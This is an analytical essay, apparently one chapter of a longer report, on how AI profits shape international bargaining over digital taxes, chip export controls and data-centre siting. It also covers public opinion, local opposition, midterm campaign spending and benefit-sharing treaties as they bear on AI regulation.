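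Taiwan and South Korea have not been able to use their hold on chips to escape American trade pressure. In November 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). The United States has proposed new tariffs on all 14, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). Any of these four could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment in reply, but carrying out the threat would cut off their best customers.

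### The dispute over digital taxes

The dispute over which countries may tax technology companies is the clearest test so far of this kind of bargaining. It began well before the AI boom, but it involves many of the same companies, and importing countries make the same objection, that they supply the customers but collect little of the tax.

Under the 2021 agreement, customer countries would have received the right to tax part of the largest multinationals' profits and given up their digital services taxes in return. The OECD published a draft treaty in October 2023. It needed ratification by at least 30 countries holding at least 600 of 999 points, which depended on where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States stood to give up the most taxable profit, and it held 486 points because so many of those companies were based there. All other countries together held 513,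 so the treaty could not take effect without American ratification, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

A senior US Treasury official has since said that any future arrangement must be "evidence-based". Leahey (2026), in *Digital Tax Tussle Isn’t Really About Evidence*, replies that nobody seriously doubts that American technology companies have an economic presence in foreign markets. He argues that the dispute is about whether Washington will accept other countries' claims on those companies' profits. Leahey expects the next proposal to fail in the same way unless one side gives in.

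The second part of the agreement, the global minimum tax, did take effect, but the United States used a threat to get its companies out of much of it. According to Clausing, the Trump administration rejected the agreement in 2025, and Republicans in Congress proposed a "revenge tax" on investors from countries whose taxes they objected to. In June 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt American companies and in exchange got congressional Republicans to drop the proposal, according to Transport Topics.

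Carrying out the threat would have been expensive for the United States too. A higher tax on foreign investors would have discouraged them from buying American assets, and the federal government borrows almost $2 trillion a year. But the other countries apparently thought they had more to lose.

OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) announces "new safe harbours" for groups whose ultimate parent is in an eligible jurisdiction, without mentioning that only the United States qualified. It says that domestic top-up taxes remain a primary way to protect local tax bases, especially in developing countries. American groups still owe those taxes, as EY (2026) confirms, which suits Ireland. But Brazil gets almost nothing from such a tax when an AI company books no profit there.

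Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that Bessent called the result a "historic victory" and notes that countries would need time to write the exemption into their own laws. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a FACT Coalition paper, Milin and Georges criticise the exemption but prefer it to the collapse of the whole system. Their preference is reasonable, since other companies still face the full rules and a future American government could rejoin.

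US threats against digital services taxes have had mixed results. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 per cent tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so it had poor alternatives to a deal. Britain introduced a 2 per cent tax in 2020 and was still charging it in June 2026.

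That month Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on "any and all Goods" from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Binkley (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*). A day earlier, the EU had ratified a deal capping most American tariffs on its exports at 15 per cent (Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The timing probably weakened the threat, because a government has less reason to make concessions for a deal that the other side says it may override.

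The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, while the European Commission expects its proposed digital tax to raise about €5.9 billion. If a 100 per cent US tariff on those goods cost the EU economy €100 billion a year, which is a guess, the tax would be worth the risk only if the chance of it provoking the tariff were below about 6 per cent.

European governments evidently doubt that Trump will carry out the threat in full. The Supreme Court struck down his biggest tariffs, and his administration now relies on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires a finding that a foreign practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. In July 2026, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking its digital competition rules, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley 2026,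 *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). USTR's November findings, however, concern a separate complaint about manufacturing capacity.

By the end of November, the European digital tax had more political support than at any time since 2018. Rudl (*In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, 2026) attributes the sudden change to Trump's political weakness and says Germany no longer seems to be blocking the tax. After a summit on 26 November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026).

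The EU has been cautious about the details, though. In October, Rudl's *Digitalsteuer über drei Ecken* (2026) described a plan to turn a levy on large companies into a digital tax that could not be labelled as such. Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026) reported that a digital levy might raise four times what the Commission expects from the current proposal.

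The tax is also tied to a contested budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech* reports that the draft budget cuts the Commission's spending plan by €204 billion and drew immediate criticism from Germany's group of frugal states and France.

### Restricting access to chips and models

Governments can also bargain with access to computing power. On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) took effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026).

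Before the rule, a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia processors in a country such as Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet, without anyone exporting the chips to China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times report of November 2026, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

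The rule also affects countries outside the dispute. A data centre operator in Malaysia who had counted on Chinese customers now needs American permission to serve them, even though the data centre uses Malaysian land and electricity.

China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's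 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The exemption protects the open-weight models that importing countries already have, but the licensing could affect their access to future ones. In the example, the open-weight model raised the importing country's outside option from 10 to 30. If China stopped releasing new models, the outside option would fall back towards 10 as the old ones became outdated. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, but the controls would let it make exceptions. If it did, a country that had relied on Chinese models would have to bargain with Beijing as well as Washington.

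Such controls work less well in practice than on paper, partly because the countries they target look for substitutes. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that China's production of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025, and expect it to be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, so money alone has not replaced Nvidia and TSMC quickly. But the controls give Chinese laboratories and chipmakers a reason to keep trying. Friendly countries also see a reason to depend less on America. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the French government is replacing some Microsoft products and other American platforms with domestic alternatives.

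Smuggling is another limit. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Rented computing power is even harder to police, because a Chinese laboratory can rent through a company registered in Singapore, and the data centre's operator may not know who the real customer is.

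The most direct cost of export controls to the country that imposes them is lost sales. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, each $10 billion of processors it can't sell costs it about $7.5 billion in gross profit. While chips are scarce, though, Nvidia can sell the same processors to other buyers and lose almost nothing, so the controls have been unusually cheap for the United States. If the shortage ends, they will cost American shareholders much more, and Nvidia will have a stronger reason to lobby against them.

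### Could democracies pool their computing power?

About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, compared with 14 per cent in China and less than 5 per cent in the EU. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to use access to attract allies as well as to restrict rivals. They propose a loose network of democracies that would approve one another's investments quickly, adopt common rules for testing AI and reporting incidents, and give members preferential access to advanced chips. Members might also agree on how to tax AI, so that they don't undercut one another.

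The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" tried to sort countries into tiers of access, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a version negotiated with allies would last longer.

Members would need something to offer in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries to find out what companies value most. In the United States, the data centre is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, and the table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

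| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One year's delay in opening | about $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with 60 per cent passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

A typical data centre project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Cutting a year from the German process would be worth more to a company than most tax breaks, so a government that could do it could ask for taxes or investment in the grid in return. The figures are rough, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, they assume that a data centre earns the same revenue wherever it is built.

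They also argue that a country or bloc that hosts enough data centres could gain power similar to that of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, because taking even a single-digit share of world computing offline would do real damage. In the short term they are probably right. Their 100-megawatt data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month at first, and a government could stop that income by cutting off the electricity.

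But such a threat would be hard to use twice. An owner can leave oil in the ground and sell it later, but chips lose value even when they sit idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace chips every four years, and IT equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of the cost of a new data centre. A company that no longer trusted its host could therefore send the next generation of chips elsewhere, and the host would lose its leverage.

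The Gulf states have different weaknesses. The United Arab Emirates comes first in the model, but it is not a democracy. In March 2026, Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres there and damaged a third in Bahrain.

American trade policy may be the greatest obstacle to the coalition. The proposal depends on partners trusting the United States to keep its promises, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that tariffs on allies would undermine it. Five months after they published the proposal, the United States proposed new tariffs on the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which would need to be among the coalition's most important members.

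### Do importing countries gain by acting together?

Importing countries can restrict foreign companies' sales in their markets, though they rarely control a supply that others need. A company that earns large rents abroad has a lot to lose from such restrictions. But a small country can threaten only a small part of those rents, and the producing country can easily single it out for punishment.

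Suppose the United States puts a tariff on Portuguese shoes. American shops can buy Spanish ones instead, so the tariff might do 10 of harm to Portugal and cost Americans only 1. By the formula, the threat is worth half of 9, or 4.5, to the United States. If the tariff covers the whole EU, shops have fewer good alternatives, and the cost to Americans might rise to 6 for each 10 of harm. The threat is then worth only 2 per country. Acting together helps countries here mainly by making retaliation cost the United States more.

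In 2020, the United States singled out France over its digital services tax. It announced 25 per cent tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, and then suspended them. An EU-wide tax would make it harder to single out one country, since every member would have adopted the same law.

The EU also has an advantage in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it respond to economic pressure by restricting foreign companies' services, intellectual property rights and access to public contracts. The United States earns much of its European income from these sources. A qualified majority of member states can decide that a foreign government is using coercion, so no single country can block the response.

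EU taxes need unanimous approval, however, so a country with a large stake in the existing arrangement can block them. Members' interests differ because the rents are unevenly spread within the EU too. If the whole €5.9 billion from the digital tax came out of profits booked in Ireland, the Irish government would lose up to about €0.9 billion a year at its 15 per cent rate. The real loss would be smaller, but Ireland would still bear a cost that Poland would not. The Netherlands has to consider how the US might treat ASML.

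The other case is the tax convention that governments are negotiating at the United Nations, where each country has one vote. In December 2024, the General Assembly approved the terms of the negotiations by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Britain, while most EU countries abstained. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Critics of the American exemption from the minimum tax say it has shifted momentum on tax reform from the OECD to the UN, according to RegFollower.

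The countries in the majority can write a treaty, but they can't make the United States sign it. Its signature matters less for one part of the package, a protocol on taxing income from services sold across borders, which would cover much of what AI companies sell. A customer's country can withhold tax from a payment without help from the seller's government, provided no existing tax treaty forbids it. Brazil, for example, has no income tax treaty with the United States. If 50 countries applied the same rate and the same definition of a service, an AI company couldn't play one against another, and each government would have less reason to fear being the only target of American tariffs.

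Even if countries tax AI jointly, the cost could still fall on their own firms, because joint action doesn't make an AI company with thin margins absorb the tax. The gains would also be unequal. India and Brazil buy much more AI than Tanzania and could probably get better terms by negotiating alone, so they would have an ongoing incentive to leave the group.

Importing countries also compete with each other for data centres, and they wouldn't need American consent to agree on limiting tax breaks. India has offered a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data-centre operators that serve customers worldwide, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save the owner of one 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. A neighbour that wants the same data centre may feel it has to match the offer. If both countries refused to offer tax breaks, the company would still need somewhere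 to build, and the two governments could compete on how quickly they connect it to the grid.

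## Who supports rules on AI when the gains are concentrated?

Governments bargain over AI safety rules as well as tax, and companies and voters argue about the same rules within each country. Where AI rents accrue could affect all these disputes, but theory gives two opposite predictions about how.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $2 billion a year and be worth $60 a year to each of 300 million residents. The total benefit is $18 billion a year and the total cost is $10 billion, so the country should adopt the rule. But each company would gladly spend $50 million to stop it, while a resident who took a day off work to campaign would lose more than $60 and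 hardly change the outcome. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes a similar argument to the economist George Stigler. If Olson and Stigler are right, the firms that earn AI rents will resist rules, and governments that depend on tax revenue from those rents may help them.

The other prediction is that people and countries that get little of the money should want strict rules, because they bear some of the risks of AI and lose little if a rule cuts the profits. Concentration also makes rules easier to agree on and enforce. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover nearly all of them. Olson's argument supports this point too, because five companies can agree on a common safety standard much more easily than five hundred can.

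Large firms may also mind rules less than small ones. If testing a model properly costs $5 million a year, that is less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. One found that the law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent without reducing their sales, and that small firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden. Another found that websites afterwards moved to fewer, larger suppliers of web technology. A company with large rents would have good reason to fight a cap on its prices or a ban on its best model, but it might therefore welcome a testing requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford.

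### Do people who expect to gain want fewer rules?

American polls show strong support for regulating AI across parties and levels of AI use. In October 2026, 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61 per cent), Democrats (74 per cent) and the heaviest users of AI, who presumably get the most consumer surplus from it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent support independent safety standards for AI companies. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping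 AI under human control. People are more likely to say yes when a question mentions no cost, so these figures probably overstate how much regulation they would accept if it made AI more expensive.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied in three ways:

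- The aim was either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would be either national or international.

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those choices can't show which aim people preferred. This implies that roughly 60 per cent of people chose safety when the aims differed.

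Support for regulating AI rises with income and education but does not vary by occupation. If the rich opposed rules to protect their investments, one would expect support to fall as income rises. However, people with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs favour safety over innovation less strongly than others do. Well-off people therefore seem more supportive of regulation in general but less supportive of strict rules.

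Income is a poor measure of AI rents because a well-paid surgeon may earn nothing from AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis covers income and occupation but not whether a person owns AI shares or works for an AI company. Its closest measure is how people expect AI to affect them personally. People who expect AI to harm them prefer safety more strongly. This is consistent with expected gains weakening support for strict rules, but general anxiety, rather than financial interest, could explain both answers. The claim that people who earn AI rents oppose rules therefore rests on theory, not survey data.

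### Opposition to data centres

Data centres are a more concrete test because their neighbours bear clear costs and get little of the money apart from a few permanent jobs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 38 per cent of Americans said data centres raise home energy costs and 6 per cent saw a positive effect. It also cites a 2025 Airedale by Modine survey in which 45 per cent expected a data centre to be good for their community and 19 per cent expected it to be bad. Airedale sells cooling equipment for data centres, so its survey deserves less weight.

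American local governments have adopted 603 restrictions on data centres in 445 counties since 2017, 534 of them in 2026 (Miklian, 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). On 3 November 2026, voters in 39 places decided 42 ballot questions about data centres. The side favouring restrictions won every one, with between 60 and 88 per cent of the vote. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted for Trump in 2024. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts 41 measures and one industry win, in Harwood, North Dakota. The counts differ partly because Gage covers ten states and Miklian eight.

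Large companies often get their way with local officials by threatening to build elsewhere. Miklian points out that the threat doesn't work on residents who want the project to go elsewhere. Their opposition supports the prediction that people who get little of the gain will demand rules. It also fits Olson's argument, because the few thousand people who live near a proposed site each have a lot at stake and can all come to the same meeting.

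Research on fracking has measured the link between local gains and support more directly. Miklian cites a study of New York towns, where residents were more likely to win a ban if they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. Researchers could make a similar comparison for data centres, between towns where the new tax revenue lowers household bills and towns that gave most of it away in tax breaks. Equally strong opposition in both would suggest that noise, water and dislike of AI companies matter more than money.

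These local votes are weak evidence about support for AI governance more widely. A town that refuses a data centre is deciding about electricity, water and noise, not whether a laboratory should test its models for dangerous abilities. Restrictions may not stop much construction. By October 2026, work had started on 16 per cent of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, compared with 47 per cent of other projects. But many of the restricted projects were announced only in 2026, and after allowing for each project's date and size, Miklian finds a gap of about 8 percentage points. The data are also consistent with no gap. Some councils exempt projects already under way, as Birmingham, Alabama, did when it paused applications for large data centres.

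### AI money in the 2026 midterms

If Olson is right, AI companies should have spent heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections to elect opponents of regulation, and some did. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z that aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that a16z's two founders gave $25 million each to the largest of these networks, Leading the Future, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million.

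By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million. Groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's influence accounted for $44.4 million, and groups that want light regulation accounted for $27.9 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, the nonprofit behind the main pro-safety network. Employees of AI companies, who earn some of the industry's largest rents as pay and shares, also gave to groups that attack the industry. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending to disagreements within the industry about what the future should look like.

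Companies that earn rents, or expect to, therefore don't act as a single group. Anthropic may support strict rules because its leaders believe what they say about the dangers of AI. It may also support them because they would cost it less than they would cost smaller developers, including start-ups that venture capital firms own shares in. Leading the Future, which is on the side that would lose, makes a similar point when it argues that regulation entrenches incumbents. The spending fits both explanations, and both could be true.

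The hardware companies that made most of the profits in 2026 are missing from Gage's list of major funders. The donors are mainly investors and model developers, who are trying to influence rules that would affect profits they hope to earn later. Chipmakers have less to fear from a law on testing models, unless it reduces demand for computing power, and they care more about export controls.

Almost all of Leading the Future's wins were in safe seats. It lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election, including the Senate race in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. These include most of the Republicans the pro-safety network supported, while the network's Democrats won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so the results are much stronger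 evidence about support for the parties than about support for regulation.

Poll results on how much voters cared about AI depend on the question asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 per cent of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote in a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue. In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two results are compatible because voters can call many issues major but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republicans.

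Candidates talked more about AI's harms than about who gets the profits. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Democratic campaign committee's suggested messages mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key House races, and many raised the distribution of gains by attacking Republicans for supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers.

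The industry's money may matter less in future because it failed so publicly in the midterms. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that AI super PACs were already changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models. He argues that members will fear the industry's campaign groups less and that AI companies will tone down their opposition. President Trump would still have to sign the law, which Hashim says is far from certain.

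### Laws in the places that earn the rents

California has more to lose from strict AI rules than almost any other place, since its budget depends on taxing technology workers' pay and gains on shares. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong objections from the industry. In September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

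The European Union mostly buys its AI from abroad, and its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The gap fits the prediction that places with large rents choose weaker rules. But the European Union also sets high fines in its privacy law, which predates the AI boom. California also regulated its most valuable industry before the federal government did. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress from San Francisco in November with support from the Public First network. His district is so heavily Democratic that his victory is weak evidence of what its voters think about AI.

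South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, and take extra precautions with the most powerful models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea has large AI rents and a lenient law, but the rents come from memory chips, which the law doesn't regulate. Stricter rules on models would cost SK hynix nothing unless they reduced demand for its chips. The government's leniency more likely protects the Korean companies that hope to compete with American and Chinese models.

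### What importing countries ask for

Lundgren and Tallberg's results differ between countries, which makes it possible to compare the publics of AI-producing and AI-importing countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Who should write the rules? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
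| Britain | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

People in the five countries that mainly import AI favour international rules, while people in the two main producers, the United States and China, don't. That fits the prediction that support comes from those left out of the gains. But Americans and Chinese might also dislike international control of anything because their countries are great powers.

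The safety column contradicts the prediction. Of the five importers, Brazil, South Africa and India have the weakest preference for safety. India and South Africa also support regulating AI the least, though a majority in both countries still seems to want it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in less developed countries care more about economic growth, and that people trust companies more when their state is less able to manage complicated technology.

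At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement did too little to address national security and offered too little practical detail on global governance. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, where the other leaders backed an initiative to expand AI skills and computing power in Africa.

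The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The following month, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

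Rents alone don't easily explain the American position. In 2023 the United States already had the leading AI companies, yet it signed a declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit calling for international cooperation on the dangers of advanced AI. It changed its position after a new president took office. China, the other country with leading model developers, voted for the UN panel, as did most of America's allies. Because so few countries produce leading models, one election can change how much support rules have among them.

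Importing countries mostly ask for access to resources such as computing power, training and models that work in their languages. India organised the working groups for its February 2026 summit around seven themes, only one of which was safe and trusted AI. Others covered skills, inclusion, economic development and wider access to AI resources. China has responded to this demand more consistently than the United States. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, and in 2025 it proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

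A safety rule that stopped companies releasing the best open-weight models would hurt countries that want free use of them. Importing countries can vote for a UN panel on AI and still oppose any limit on model releases, so votes for "AI governance" are a poor measure of support for safety rules.

Military AI is an exception. In November 2025, more than 150 countries supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for progress on rules for autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia were among the few to vote against it. Most of the countries in favor will never build such weapons but could become their targets, so a ban might protect them while requiring them to give up little. Lundgren and Tallberg find that people's preference for international rules is strongest for warfare.

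### Sharing the benefits to win support

Producing countries could offer importing countries part of the gains in return for accepting safety limits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or social benefits. It identifies three main motives for sharing: reducing poverty, giving poorer countries more control over the technology they depend on, and the strategic aim of gaining allies, customers or support for the producing country's safety rules.

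| What a country could share | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The means to build AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Could help others build dangerous systems |
| Access to AI | Cheaper subscriptions, programming interfaces, open-weight models | Users stay dependent on the supplier, or misuse the model |
| Money | A share of profits or tax revenue, shares in AI companies, a global fund | Taxpayers or shareholders have to pay |

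Safety agreements face a collective action problem, as Dennis and colleagues explain. Every country benefits if the others behave carefully, but each can gain by ignoring the rules and attracting AI companies. Reserving benefits for members makes joining more attractive. Suppose a country loses 8 by joining, because it gives up a domestic AI project and has to check who buys its chips, and the producing countries promise it benefits worth 12. It should join only if it thinks the chance that they will deliver is more than two-thirds (8 ÷ 12).

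That probability may well be lower. Dennis and colleagues warn that a producing country could withdraw the benefits after others had come to rely on them, leaving the recipients more vulnerable than before. The United States announced a $100 million partnership in 2024 to support AI in developing countries, then closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point to earlier disappointments. Countries that supplied genetic material for medical research have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, and the UN's promise that space exploration would benefit all humankind has done little for poorer countries. They expect the United States and China to use benefit sharing mainly to win influence.

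Sharing could also make AI more dangerous. In some models of AI competition, giving technology to a country that is behind makes it more likely to join the race. Giving money is safer, although a government could spend it on chips. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit the risk by combining redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities spreading, and it treats safety as a condition for sharing. If the producing countries decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share, importers may suspect them of protecting their own companies.

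The cost depends on what countries share. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription for 100 million people would cost $24 billion a year at full price, though companies could provide it for less. Training engineers and improving internet connections in a few countries would cost far less, and Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects like these. But cheap projects are less likely to persuade a government to give up something it values.

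Importing countries also need something to offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India, OpenAI's second-largest market. Malaysia and Singapore could offer to help stop chip smuggling. Tanzania has no frontier laboratory to give up and few chips to monitor, so a producing country that shares benefits only to win support for safety rules has little reason to pay it. With that motive, most of the money would go to middle-income countries, and the poorest would have to rely on generosity.

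### Two treaties that shared benefits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay those countries' extra costs. The treaty also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Without them, growing sales of refrigerators in both countries could have undone much of the progress.

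Concentrated production also made it easier to limit CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont, the largest, supported international limits from 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. An AI company that is good at making safe models could likewise support strict rules because it expects to sell more under them.

AI has no equivalent of the substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food as cold, but a country that gives up a powerful AI model may get nothing as useful in return. Engineers could also estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, so the fund knew roughly what to pay. Nobody can estimate the cost of not building a dangerous model in the same way. The fund also paid countries to stop using something, whereas most countries want to use more AI. The $965 million that the fund's members agreed for 2024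 to 2026 is about what Nvidia earns in a little over a day, and a programme that gave poorer countries real access to AI would need much more.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is roughly an exchange of safety commitments for access to technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised to accept international inspections and not to acquire such weapons. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that already had it, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could propose something similar for AI, modelled on its Atoms for Peace programme of 1953. Members would commit to developing AI safely and keep the most dangerous models from non-members.

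Most countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and very few have built weapons since. But the bargain has had the problems that critics of benefit sharing expect. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to disarm, and importing countries might complain similarly if AI companies kept the best models for themselves.

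Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and how far a plant has enriched it. Reactors mostly need much less enrichment than bombs, so there is a rough line between peaceful and military use. An AI model that helps a chemist develop medicines may also help someone make a poison, and copying its parameters leaves no physical material for an inspector to measure. Large clusters of chips are easier to find, so an AI treaty would probably have to rely on monitoring computing power. That would work better for overseeing the training of new models than for controlling open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

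The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered most for countries such as Sweden and Japan, which could have built weapons and chose not to. Few countries could train a leading AI model today, so an AI treaty would initially need commitments from only a handful of governments. If training a dangerous model became cheap enough for fifty countries, all of them would have that ability to give up, and the countries producing AI would have to offer benefits to many more governments.
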